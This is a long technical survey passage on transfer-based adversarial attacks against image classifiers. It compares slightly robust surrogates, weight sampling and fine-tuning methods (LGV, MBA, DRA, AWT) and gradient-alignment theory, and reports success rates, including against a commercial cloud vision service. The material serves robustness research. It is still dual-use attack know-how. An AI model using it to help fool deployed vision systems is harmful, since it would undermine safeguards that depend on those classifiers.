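For each batch, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the parameters to make the network classify the perturbed images correctly. The training budget $\rho$ controls how robust the network becomes. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary training. A larger $\rho$ forces the network to keep its prediction over a wider region around each image, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean images.

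The training budget limits the perturbations used to train the surrogate, while the attack budget $\varepsilon$ limits the perturbation later crafted on it. The two can differ greatly. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used surrogates with training budgets from 0 to 5 and gave every attack a budget of 16/255. They measured the training budget by the perturbation's overall length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) and the attack budget by the largest change to any pixel value. An attack that changes all 150,528 values by 16/255 has a length of about 24, while the training budget that worked best against convolutional targets was about 0.1. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes each value by about 0.07 on the 0–255 scale.

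### Why a slightly robust surrogate might transfer better

The usual argument is about features, the patterns that a network's units respond to. A tiny perturbation can reverse some features. If a feature $w \cdot x$ has a weight vector of length 1, a perturbation of length $\rho$ can shift its value by at most $\rho$. Suppose the value is typically 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for another. Adversarial training at $\rho = 0.01$ weakens this feature but leaves it useful. At $\rho = 0.1$, the perturbation can reverse it, so the network learns to ignore it. A feature with typical values of 2 and −2 survives training at $\rho = 0.1$ but not at $\rho = 3$.

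An attack on an ordinary surrogate may succeed by reversing a few fragile features that only this surrogate relies on. A slightly robust surrogate does not use the most fragile features, so the attack has to alter more robust ones, which other networks may share. But too much robustness should reduce transfer, because ordinary targets rely on many moderately fragile features that a strongly robust surrogate ignores, and an attack on that surrogate need not change them. This reasoning assumes that the most fragile features are also the most specific to one model, which only experiments can show.

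### Slight robustness in targeted attacks

Springer and colleagues used ready-made ResNet-50s that differed in their training budgets. They took 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, and ran 300-step targeted attacks with momentum, input diversity and a smoothed gradient. The attack raised the raw score of the chosen class. The table shows how often the target then predicted that class:

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 1$ |
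|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 (version 2) | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Success against every convolutional target peaked at a training budget of about 0.1. Attacks on the two transformers needed a more robust surrogate. CLIP is the most surprising case, since its developers trained it to match images with written descriptions rather than sort them into ImageNet's classes.

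The best training budget also depends on the attack's loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the average over the eight convolutional networks was 12.8% for the ordinary surrogate, 53.5% with a budget of 0.1 and 61.2% with a budget of 1. An attacker who uses 0.1 without testing other budgets may therefore lose some of the benefit.

Springer and colleagues report a similar rise and fall when they count any misclassification as a success, though that count includes images the target gets wrong without a perturbation. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10, less strongly. By contrast, when the targets were themselves adversarially trained, at $\rho = 3$, examples from ordinary surrogates hardly transferred, and success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

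To test the argument about shared features, Springer and colleagues perturbed each of 990 images until its features in the surrogate's second-to-last layer resembled those of a chosen image, and did this for ten chosen images. They then measured the cosine similarity between the features of the perturbed and chosen images in the target model. With VGG16 as the target, the similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 for one adversarially trained at $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.33 for one trained at $\rho = 5$. With ViT as the target, it was 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09, respectively.

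This fits the argument well. Perturbations from slightly robust surrogates carry over many features, and the benefit disappears at about the strength where targeted attacks also get worse. But the test uses the same surrogates and nearly the same attack, so anything else that makes slightly robust surrogates better would probably improve both results. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the rise and fall to a trade-off between model smoothness and gradient similarity.

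### The attack needs room to work

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also varied the attack budget. They ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s using ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. These are average success rates over four ordinarily trained targets:

| Attack budget | Untargeted, ordinary surrogate | Untargeted, robust surrogate | Targeted, ordinary surrogate | Targeted, robust surrogate |
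|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.3% | 16.6% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 8/255 | 27.1% | 58.1% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 59.1% | 97.1% | 33.3% | 89.1% |

With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the robust surrogate raises the success rate of untargeted attacks by about five points and barely changes that of targeted ones. At 16/255, the gains are 38 and 56 points, respectively. The feature argument plausibly explains the difference, since sturdier features take a larger change to alter, and a small budget may not allow one.

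The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary surrogate was already strong. At 8/255, the robust surrogate raised untargeted success from 81.1% to 86.9% and targeted success from 46.1% to 60.3%. At 4/255, it did worse than the ordinary one against DenseNet-121 (65.3% versus 70.7%). Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the best training budget depended on both the dataset and the attack budget.

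### Adding SGM to a robust surrogate

An adversarially trained surrogate still has skip connections, so the attacker can also reweight its gradient. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested this combination. They call the method of Springer and colleagues RFA, and ran it for ten steps at a budget of 16, with untargeted attacks and ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Target | PGD | RFA | RFA with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
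| VGG19 | 43.5% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| SENet-154 | 17.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Inception-v4 | 13.7% | 66.5% | 75.1% |
| Visformer-S | 8.8% | 60.7% | 73.3% |
| TNT-S | 13.3% | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| ConViT-B | 2.8% | 36.8% | 51.4% |
| Average of ten targets | 25.5% | 73.3% | 81.6% |

Changing the weights improves transfer far more here than changing the backward pass. But the two methods complement each other, since SGM adds 14.6 points to RFA on ConViT-B, compared with about five to plain PGD. Masking unimportant parameters (MUP) adds only 1.8 points to RFA on average, compared with 8.3 for SGM.

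The size of the benefit depends on the surrogate's architecture. With ViT-B, RFA raised the average over the same ten targets from 12.0% to 35.4%, and adding SGM raised it to 40.0%. With Inception-v3, the three figures were 17.1%, 26.7% and 35.4%, so SGM added almost as much as the robust weights did.

### "Defense That Attacks"

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, asked whether adversarial training generally makes networks better surrogates. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and compared them with ordinary versions from TensorFlow's collection. To save computation, they used "free" adversarial training, which replays each batch several times (here four) and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. During training, the perturbation could change each pixel value by at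 most 2 on the 0–255 scale.

Awad and colleagues chose four small architectures as surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets, because testing every pair among 72 networks would have taken too much computation. They used an ordinary and a robust version of each. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation budget of 16 with momentum integrated gradients (MIG). At each step, this attack averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and weights each pixel's average by how far the pixel is from black.

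They report the target's accuracy on the attacked images, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The averages by type of network, worked out from their results for each pair, are:

| Surrogate → target | Ordinary → ordinary | Robust → ordinary | Ordinary → robust | Robust → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional → transformer | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
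| Transformer → convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| Transformer → transformer | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |
| All pairs | 32.9% | 26.6% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Against robust targets, the robust surrogate did better in all 32 pairs, usually by a wide margin. Without an attack, these targets classified 64.3% of the images correctly on average. Examples crafted on ordinary surrogates lowered this accuracy by 16 points, while those crafted on robust surrogates lowered it by 51.

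The advantage against ordinary targets is only about six points on average. It is largest, at nearly 18 points, when examples transfer from convolutional networks to the transformer. The ordinary surrogate did better in five of the 32 pairs, and in three of those, both models come from the same family: DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 and B7, and ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base. Awad and colleagues suggest that closely related models share even their narrow features. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate from that family.

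The transformer rows call for some caution because the experiment has only one transformer surrogate and one transformer target. The last row therefore describes a single pair, and the figure for the robust version of that pair is 11.95% in the paper's text but 6.90% in its full results.

Awad and colleagues argue that the adversarial examples transfer well because robust networks learn to rely on the same meaningful parts of an object and so share weaknesses. In a picture of an ostrich, for example, the pixels that most influenced the robust DenseNet-121 outlined the head, body and legs, while the ordinary DenseNet-121 relied on feather texture and background. A few such pictures illustrate the idea but cannot establish it for 36 architectures. The robust networks also shared much of their training recipe, which may have made them unusually alike.

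The adversarially trained networks are also not very robust. The DenseNet-121 classified 63.5% of clean images correctly, but only 33.3% under a direct PGD attack with a budget of 2 and 8.1% with a budget of 5. None of the 36 networks exceeded 13% at a budget of 5. The transfer attack used a budget of 16, eight times the training budget, so its success against these networks does not show that adversarial training fails at the budgets it was meant to cover.

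The results do not necessarily contradict the finding that only slight robustness helps. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 2 does have a length of about 3, and at a training budget of 3 the surrogates of Springer and colleagues had lost most of their advantage in the feature test. But limiting the change to each pixel value is less demanding than limiting the length to 3, because the length limit also allows much larger changes to a few pixels. Awad and colleagues tried only one training budget, so they could not have found a peak. A weaker budget might have given them more than six points against ordinary targets.

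### When robust surrogates do worse

A larger comparison found the opposite result for ordinary targets. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 models. Their robust models came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended networks from many research groups. They ranked these by accuracy under a strong direct attack and used the worst, the median and the best as surrogates. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rates, averaged over all nine:

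| Dataset and attack budget | Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Median robust | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Median robust | 20.9 | 9.0 |

For robust targets, this agrees with Awad and colleagues' result and suggests that a shared training recipe was not the only reason for it. For ordinary targets, robust surrogates did far worse. The one clear exception was an attack that first fine-tunes the surrogate at a high learning rate, which may undo much of the adversarial training.

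The smaller attack budget probably explains part of the disagreement, but it cannot explain all of it, because the robust surrogate of Zhang, Hu and colleagues still had a small advantage at 4/255. The rest may come from the stronger robustness of the RobustBench models. RobustBench ranks networks by how well they withstand perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255, the same budgets the attacker had here, so its models are likely to ignore many features that ordinary targets use. The choice of ordinary surrogates may also have mattered, since Fenaux and colleagues used the ones recommended by each attack's inventors where they could.

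They found that more robust surrogates did not consistently produce examples that transferred better to robust targets. Across ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but an attacker evidently does not need the most robust network available.

### Published robust weights

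Robust ImageNet classifiers take a lot of compute to train, but many researchers publish theirs. Springer and colleagues built their whole attack from downloaded models. Awad and colleagues call this an ecosystem risk because each team that releases a robust model gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other teams' models. They propose that evaluations of robust models also measure how well adversarial examples crafted on them transfer.

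Robust surrogates pose the clearest risk to other robust models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a robust surrogate added 17.2 points to the robust targets' error rate, compared with 4.6 for the best attack with an ordinary surrogate. For ordinary targets, the risk comes mainly from slightly robust surrogates and large perturbations.

Robust training still protected the defender in the experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, even when the attacker chose the best surrogate and attack. The highest average error rate on ImageNet was 71.1% for ordinary targets and 36.5% for robust ones, and on CIFAR-10 it was 98.4% and 29.5%. Robust training also raised error on clean images by about four percentage points on ImageNet and six on CIFAR-10. But in the results of Awad and colleagues, where the attack far exceeded the perturbation budget used in training, attacks from robust surrogates left robust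 targets with lower accuracy (13.2%) than ordinary targets (26.6%).

Defenders could also keep secret whether their model is robust, so that attackers don't know which kind of surrogate to use. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game and found that secrecy helps very little. For any single attack, knowing the defender's choice raised the expected error rate by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, knowing the defender's choice made no difference on CIFAR-10 and added 0.18 points on ImageNet.

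Withholding the weights of robust models would probably hinder attackers more than hiding the defence would, but attackers could still train their own surrogates. Withholding them would also make defences harder to test. Fenaux and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks craft examples only on ordinary surrogates, and calculate that this understates the damage to robust models by a factor of up to 3.7.

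## Fine-tuning and sampling the surrogate's weights

Adversarial training is one way to improve a surrogate's gradient by changing its weights. Other methods change the weights with ordinary fine-tuning, random noise or a few updates during the attack. Their results are often attributed to "flatness", but the word refers to different properties in different papers.

### Three kinds of flatness

A region of weight space is flat if the loss on ordinary images hardly changes when the weights move a short distance in any direction. Papers on transfer often run this together with two claims about the input:

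- **Flat in the weights:** $L(x, y; w+v)$ stays close to $L(x, y; w)$ for clean images $x$ and small weight changes $v$.
- **Smooth in the input:** the gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y; w)$ changes slowly as $x$ moves.
- **Flat around the adversarial example:** $L(x^{adv}+r, y; w)$ stays high for small changes $r$ to the adversarial image.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. The rescaling that affects BPA multiplies one ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10. This leaves the smoothness in the input unchanged but makes the loss ten times as sensitive to changes in the second layer's weights. A loss that is linear in the input is perfectly smooth because its gradient is constant, but it still rises or falls around every image.

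In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) suggest that flatness might help because the target's loss resembles a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's. If so, an adversarial example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the target's peak, while one on a broad plateau still has a high loss on the target. This argument concerns flatness around the adversarial example, so weights in a flat region of the loss help only if they produce adversarial examples that also lie in flat regions.

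### Collecting and sampling weights

Gubri and colleagues' method, Large Geometric Vicinity (LGV), takes an ordinary trained network and continues training it at a high learning rate that never falls. For ResNet-50 they used 0.05, half the original training's starting rate. This pushes the network out of the region where training had settled, and the training loss rises from 0.95 to 3.1. LGV saves the weights four times per epoch for ten epochs. It then shuffles the 40 sets of weights and runs I-FGSM, using the gradient of a different set at each step.

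The attack takes the same computation as one on a single model but needs more memory for the extra weights. The additional training needs the ImageNet training set and takes less than 8% as long as the original training. Five epochs come close to the full result on most targets. Learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 all work well, but at a rate of 1 the success rate against another ResNet-50 falls from 95% to 9%. Gubri and colleagues tuned these settings on separate images but against the same eight targets, which a real attacker could not do.

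At a budget of 4/255, LGV raised the average success rate over the eight targets from 23.1% to 70.9%. It did so even though the collected networks have a combined accuracy of only 70.8%, compared with 76.1% for the original.

The More Bayesian Attack (MBA), from Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, draws new weights instead of reusing a fixed collection. Bayesian learning treats a network's weights as uncertain and describes them by a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights that could explain the training data. The exact posterior is out of reach for a large network, so MBA uses a normal distribution around a trained set of weights. At each attack step it samples $M$ sets of weights $w_i$ and raises their average loss:

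$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L(x', y; w_i), \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat w,\, \Sigma)$$

The attacker can take $\hat w$ straight from a ready-made model and add the same amount of noise to every weight, which needs no training. But some of the sampled networks will then be poor classifiers. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune $\hat w$ so that its neighbours also work well. Averaging the training loss over many noisy copies would be expensive, so they train against the worst small change to the weights. To first order, that change points along the loss gradient, and the objective becomes

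$$\min_{\hat w}\; L(\hat w) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_{\hat w} L(\hat w)\rVert_2$$

where $L$ is now the average loss on the training data. The second term penalises a loss that is steep in the weights. Each update estimates its effect from the gradients at $\hat w$ and at a slightly shifted point, so a batch takes two gradient computations instead of one. Transfer improves as $\lambda$ grows, and then drops sharply once it is too large.

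The full version of MBA also uses SWAG to estimate how much each weight should vary. SWAG records the mean and variance of the weights during fine-tuning. As in LGV, fine-tuning takes ten epochs on ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.05.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps, MBA averaged a 91.3% success rate over ten convolutional targets, compared with 72.3% for LGV and 27.7% for plain I-FGSM. Transformers were harder to fool, with success rates of 21.7% on ViT-B and 43.5% on DeiT-B. Among adversarially trained targets, MBA raised the success rate from 9.5% to 67.1% on an EfficientNet but only from 9.3% to 11.0% on a ResNet-50. A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), extends the Bayesian treatment to the inputs, in effect adding random changes to the image as well as to the weights.

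### Fine-tuning a single surrogate

An attacker can also put all the effort into one network. The Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA), from *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, builds on the low-density hypothesis behind IAA. An ordinary attack follows $-\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in which the surrogate's confidence in the true class falls fastest. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that this matches the direction in which the density of the class's images falls fastest. The distance to minimise is

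$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\big\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)\big\rVert_2^2$$

After expanding the square, integration by parts removes the unknown density from the product term, as it does for AAI, and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\big\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big\rVert_2^2 + 2\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

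Both remaining terms depend only on the surrogate and labelled images. The first shortens the input gradient. The second rewards attack directions that spread apart, as AAI does, but without normalising them first. DRA estimates the trace with one random vector per image. It then multiplies the resulting loss by 6 and adds it to the usual classification loss.

The two losses pull against each other. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier satisfies

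$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

so its gradient matches DRA's goal only where the overall density of images $p(x)$ is level. Fine-tuning with DRA does lower the surrogate's accuracy. The DRA experiments included a comparison with three ResNet-50s that other researchers' methods had fine-tuned for better classification, and the less accurate DRA model transferred far better. Test accuracy is evidently a poor guide to transfer here.

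DRA takes 20 epochs on ImageNet at eight hours each, or 160 hours on one V100 graphics processor. These are the success rates of a ten-step attack from ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255:

| Target | PGD | SGM | PGD on the DRA surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 53.0% | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| SENet-154 | 24.8% | 61.3% | 93.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 20.9% | 53.7% | 95.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 17.6% | 42.9% | 92.6% |
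| ViT-B | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.5% |
| Average of nine targets | 34.7% | 62.4% | 92.2% |

The gains extend to targeted attacks. After 300 steps, VGG19 assigned 87.8% of the images to the chosen class, up from 1.4% with the original surrogate. On Google Cloud Vision, DRA removed the true label from 86.6% of 500 images, compared with 50.6% for PGD. DRA also fooled a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 1/255 in 63.2% of cases, compared with 2.9% for PGD. The attack budget was 16 times that training budget, so the result is little evidence of how DRA would perform against strongly robust models.

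Model Alignment needs much less training. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, fine-tune the surrogate for one epoch on its original training images. They train it to match the class probabilities of a second network, the witness model, instead of the true labels, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities as the loss. The witness can be smaller than the surrogate, for example a ResNet-18 for a ResNet-50, and the attacker can use several at once. This is meant to make the surrogate rely on features that another network also uses. At a budget of 4/255, aligned surrogates produced more transferable examples with a wide range of existing attacks.

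### Tuning the weights during the attack

All the fine-tuning so far happens before the attack and needs the training data. Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT), which appeared in 2025, needs only the image under attack and its label. Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, update the weights $\theta$ at every step, using the loss on the current adversarial image $x_t$ plus the loss on the clean one:

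$$L_{\mathrm{AWT}}(\theta) = L(x_t, y; \theta) + L(x, y; \theta)$$

Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Move the weights a little in the direction that raises $L_{\mathrm{AWT}}$, to find a nearby set of weights that does worse.
2. Compute the gradient of $L_{\mathrm{AWT}}$ there, and use it to update the original weights so that the loss falls.
3. Sample 20 random images around $x_t$. For each, compute the input gradient there and at a second point a short step away, and average all 40 gradients.
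4. Add momentum and take an ordinary sign step.

After the attack, AWT restores the original weights. The first two steps favour weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, much as MBA's fine-tuning does. They also train the surrogate to classify the adversarial image correctly, so AWT resembles very brief adversarial training on one image. Chen and colleagues describe AWT only as a search for flatness, and their results don't separate the two effects.

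The third step comes from PGN, an earlier attack that looks for flat peaks in the input alone, so a comparison with PGN shows what the weight updates add. These are average success rates at a budget of 16/255 with ten steps:

| Surrogate | Targets | MI-FGSM | PGN | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Nine transformers | 15.2% | 52.9% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Four convolutional networks | 34.8% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
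| ResNet-101 | Nine transformers | 22.0% | 64.9% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-101 | Four convolutional networks | 43.3% | 82.8% | 84.2% |

Most of the improvement over MI-FGSM comes from averaging gradients around the image, and the weight updates add 1 to 9 points. Chen and colleagues also added the updates to four attacks that transform the image, which raised the average over nine targets by 5 to 16 points. AWT needs two extra backward passes per step. That is a small addition to PGN's 40 gradients, but it would triple the computation of plain MI-FGSM. AWT also works best when the weights are tuned separately for each image, which makes it awkward to attack many images in one batch.

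Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, use a similar loss for a different purpose. Their method, BMAT, finds a good perturbation from which to start a standard attack. It updates the perturbation and the surrogate's weights together, again changing the weights to reduce the loss on both the adversarial and the clean image. It then tests the resulting perturbation on a second model, Inception-v3 in the ImageNet experiments, and uses the result to improve the starting perturbation. BMAT resets the weights for every batch. Liu and colleagues report a 26.2% gain in success across ten ImageNet targets and 16 base attacks. Some of this gain may come from the second model, since PAS also gained from using one to choose its path weights.

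### What the flatness experiments measured

Several of these papers present measurements as evidence that flatness explains transfer. The measurements concern different things:

| Method | Measurement | Property |
|---|---|---|
| LGV | Curvature of the training loss in the weights | Flat in the weights |
| LGV | Loss around adversarial images | Flat around the adversarial example |
| MBA | Accuracy after random weight changes | Flat in the weights |
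| Model Alignment | Length of the input gradient | Steepness in the input |
| Model Alignment | Loss around one adversarial image | Flat around the adversarial example |
| AWT | Lengths of weight and input gradients, compared across images | A link between weights and input |
| DRA | How unusual the images look, and whether surrogates agree | None of the three |

Gubri and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, which gives the curvature in the sharpest direction. It was 558 for the original ResNet-50, 168 on average for individual LGV networks and 30 for the network made by averaging all 40 sets of weights. They also plotted the loss on planes through a clean image and two adversarial versions of it, averaged over 500 images. LGV's adversarial examples were in broad regions of high loss, while those from the original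 network were at sharp peaks.

LGV's own results show that flatness is not enough for transfer. Individual LGV networks are flatter in weight space than the original network, and the adversarial examples made on them are also flatter, yet the original is generally the better surrogate. Flatness may still matter when other things are equal, but the LGV networks are also less accurate, and flatness evidently did not make up for whatever they lost.

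For MBA, Li and colleagues reported the accuracy of 100 copies of a CIFAR-10 network with noise added to their weights. Before fine-tuning, the worst copy was 1.1 points less accurate than the network without noise. After fine-tuning, the gap was 0.7 points, and both the worst copy and the noise-free network were more accurate. Fine-tuning had therefore made the loss surface somewhat flatter around the weights, but these results do not directly measure its flatness around the input.

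Ma and colleagues found that alignment shortened ResNet-50's input gradient from 0.056 to 0.032 on clean images and from 0.453 to 0.171 on adversarial ones. They call this smoothing, but a gradient can be short and still change quickly. A network's gradients can also shrink just because it becomes less confident, as networks trained on another model's probabilities tend to do. A sign-based attack ignores the gradient's length, so the shorter gradient cannot by itself explain the better transfer. Their plots of the loss around adversarial examples illustrate the effect but don't test it, because they chose an image for which the example made with the aligned surrogate fooled the target and the one made with the original did not.

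Chen and colleagues infer that flattening the loss in the weights will also flatten it in the input, because the lengths of the loss gradients in the weights and in the input had a correlation of 0.93 across images. This correlation does not show that making one network flatter in its weights makes it flatter in the input. Both gradients contain the same factor from the end of the network, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. This factor is close to zero for any image that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, so the two lengths would rise and fall together across images in almost any classifier.

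They also propose scoring attacks by how much the surrogate's output on an adversarial image changes when random noise is added to the weights. A lower score should mean better transfer. Among 100 adversarial images made with MI-FGSM on ResNet-50, the score correlated at −0.64 with the effect on VGG16. It was less reliable for comparing attacks. At the smallest noise level, PGN scored 0.224 and MI-FGSM 0.193, although PGN's examples fooled transformers more than three times as often. Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors from sampling too few weight changes.

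### One better gradient or many models?

LGV and MBA change the surrogate's weights and also use many versions of it, so their headline results don't show which change matters. The LGV experiments come closest to separating the two, because every variant uses exactly one gradient per step. These are averages over the eight targets at 4/255:

| Surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 23.1% |
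| Original, with new random noise in the weights at each step | 31.4% |
| One network with the average of the 40 LGV weight sets | 50.3% |
| That network, with new random noise at each step | 55.8% |
| The 40 LGV networks in turn | 70.9% |

A single network with averaged weights achieves 27 of the 48 points that LGV gains, and using the 40 networks in turn adds the other 21. Both gains require many sets of weights, because the individual networks do worse than the original. Gubri and colleagues show that if the 40 sets lie close together, the gradient of the averaged network is approximately the average of the 40 gradients. Averaging the weights therefore provides part of the benefit of averaging the models, with less computation.

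How the weights vary also matters. Adding noise to the weights helped because the network's layers turn it into structured changes in the gradient, but adding noise directly to the input gradient did not help at any strength. The differences between LGV's weight sets work better still. When Gubri and colleagues took these differences from one LGV run and added them to the averaged network from an independent run, the result beat random noise by 8.6 points on average. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that MBA worked about as well when each weight varied independently as when some of the correlations between weights were kept. They started from weights already tuned to tolerate noise, which may make the exact directions less important.

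The MBA results separate sampling from fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 column averages six targets at 4/255, and the ImageNet column averages VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet at 8/255:

| Weights | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no sampling | 43.1% | 31.5% |
| Original, sampled with equal noise | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned, sampled with equal noise | 79.0% | 82.9% |
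| Fine-tuned, sampled with SWAG and noise | 83.4% | 92.7% |

Sampling alone adds 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. It also raises the average for FGSM, a single-step attack, from 27.1% to 40.2% over all ten ImageNet targets, so the benefit does not depend on switching models between steps. Fine-tuning then adds slightly more than sampling did. The last row is harder to interpret because the version with SWAG also used a learning rate 50 times higher. LGV's success suggests that the learning rate could account for some of the improvement.

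DRA shows that an attacker needs only one model, and one gradient per step, if the model's weights are right. Adding models doesn't always help much. Li and colleagues attacked four ordinary networks with different architectures together and averaged a 46.6% success rate over seven targets, while MBA reached 92.2% on the same targets with versions of a single ResNet-50.

Changing the backward pass of a surrogate whose weights have already been modified often helps little or makes transfer worse. Adding SGM to LGV lowered the average from 70.9% to 66.4%, although it helped against VGG19 and the two Inception targets. With a DRA-tuned DenseNet-121, SGM lowered the average over eight targets from 96.5% to 84.9%. DRA trains the full input gradient to point in a particular direction, and SGM probably undoes some of that training by reweighting the gradient's paths through the network. LinBP raised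 MBA's average by less than one point. The two kinds of change don't always conflict, since SGM improved attacks from slightly robust surrogates.

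## Which surrogate properties predict transfer

Fine-tuning a surrogate changes its accuracy, smoothness and gradient direction at once, so a higher success rate doesn't show which change was responsible. Researchers have proposed several measurable properties as predictors of transfer. Much of the support for them comes from comparing surrogates that differ in many ways. A few experiments that deliberately change one property give stronger evidence.

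### Gradient alignment and gradient size

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the target's loss $L_t$ on a finished adversarial example. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L_t(x+\delta) \approx L_t(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla L_t(x)$$

Suppose the attacker may move the image by a total distance $\varepsilon$. To first order, the best move against the surrogate follows its gradient $\nabla L_s$ for that whole distance. Substituting this move gives the increase in the target's loss:

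$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_s\cdot\nabla L_t}{\lVert\nabla L_s\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target's gradient would have $\cos\theta = 1$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the best possible increase that a transfer attack obtains.

If a target's gradient is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a direct attack raises the target's loss by 0.5. A surrogate gradient of $(10, 1)$ has a cosine of 0.68 with the target's, so the transfer attack raises the loss by 0.34. A surrogate gradient of $(4, -3)$ is perpendicular to the target's, so the transfer attack doesn't raise the loss. Multiplying either surrogate's gradient by 100 changes none of these results, but doubling the target's gradient doubles each loss increase. Gradient size therefore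 predicts how vulnerable a target is but, to first order, doesn't matter when choosing a surrogate.

Attacks such as I-FGSM limit the change to each pixel and use only the signs of the gradient, so the cosine predicts their transfer less accurately. The surrogate with gradient $(10, 1)$ has the same signs as the target, and a sign step raises the target's loss by 0.7, the maximum possible within the pixel limit. The perpendicular surrogate differs from the target in one sign, and its step lowers the target's loss by 0.1.

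Adversarial examples can transfer even when the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients is small. On CIFAR-10, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* measured an average similarity of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and a VGG16. PGD examples from such a ResNet-18 still fooled VGG16 71.4% of the time at a budget of 8/255. A direct attack on the target usually raises the loss far more than a misclassification requires, so a transferred attack can often succeed with a fraction of that increase.

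### Complexity and the variability of the loss

Demontis and colleagues tested their theory on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of several kinds of classifier, including linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times with different splits.

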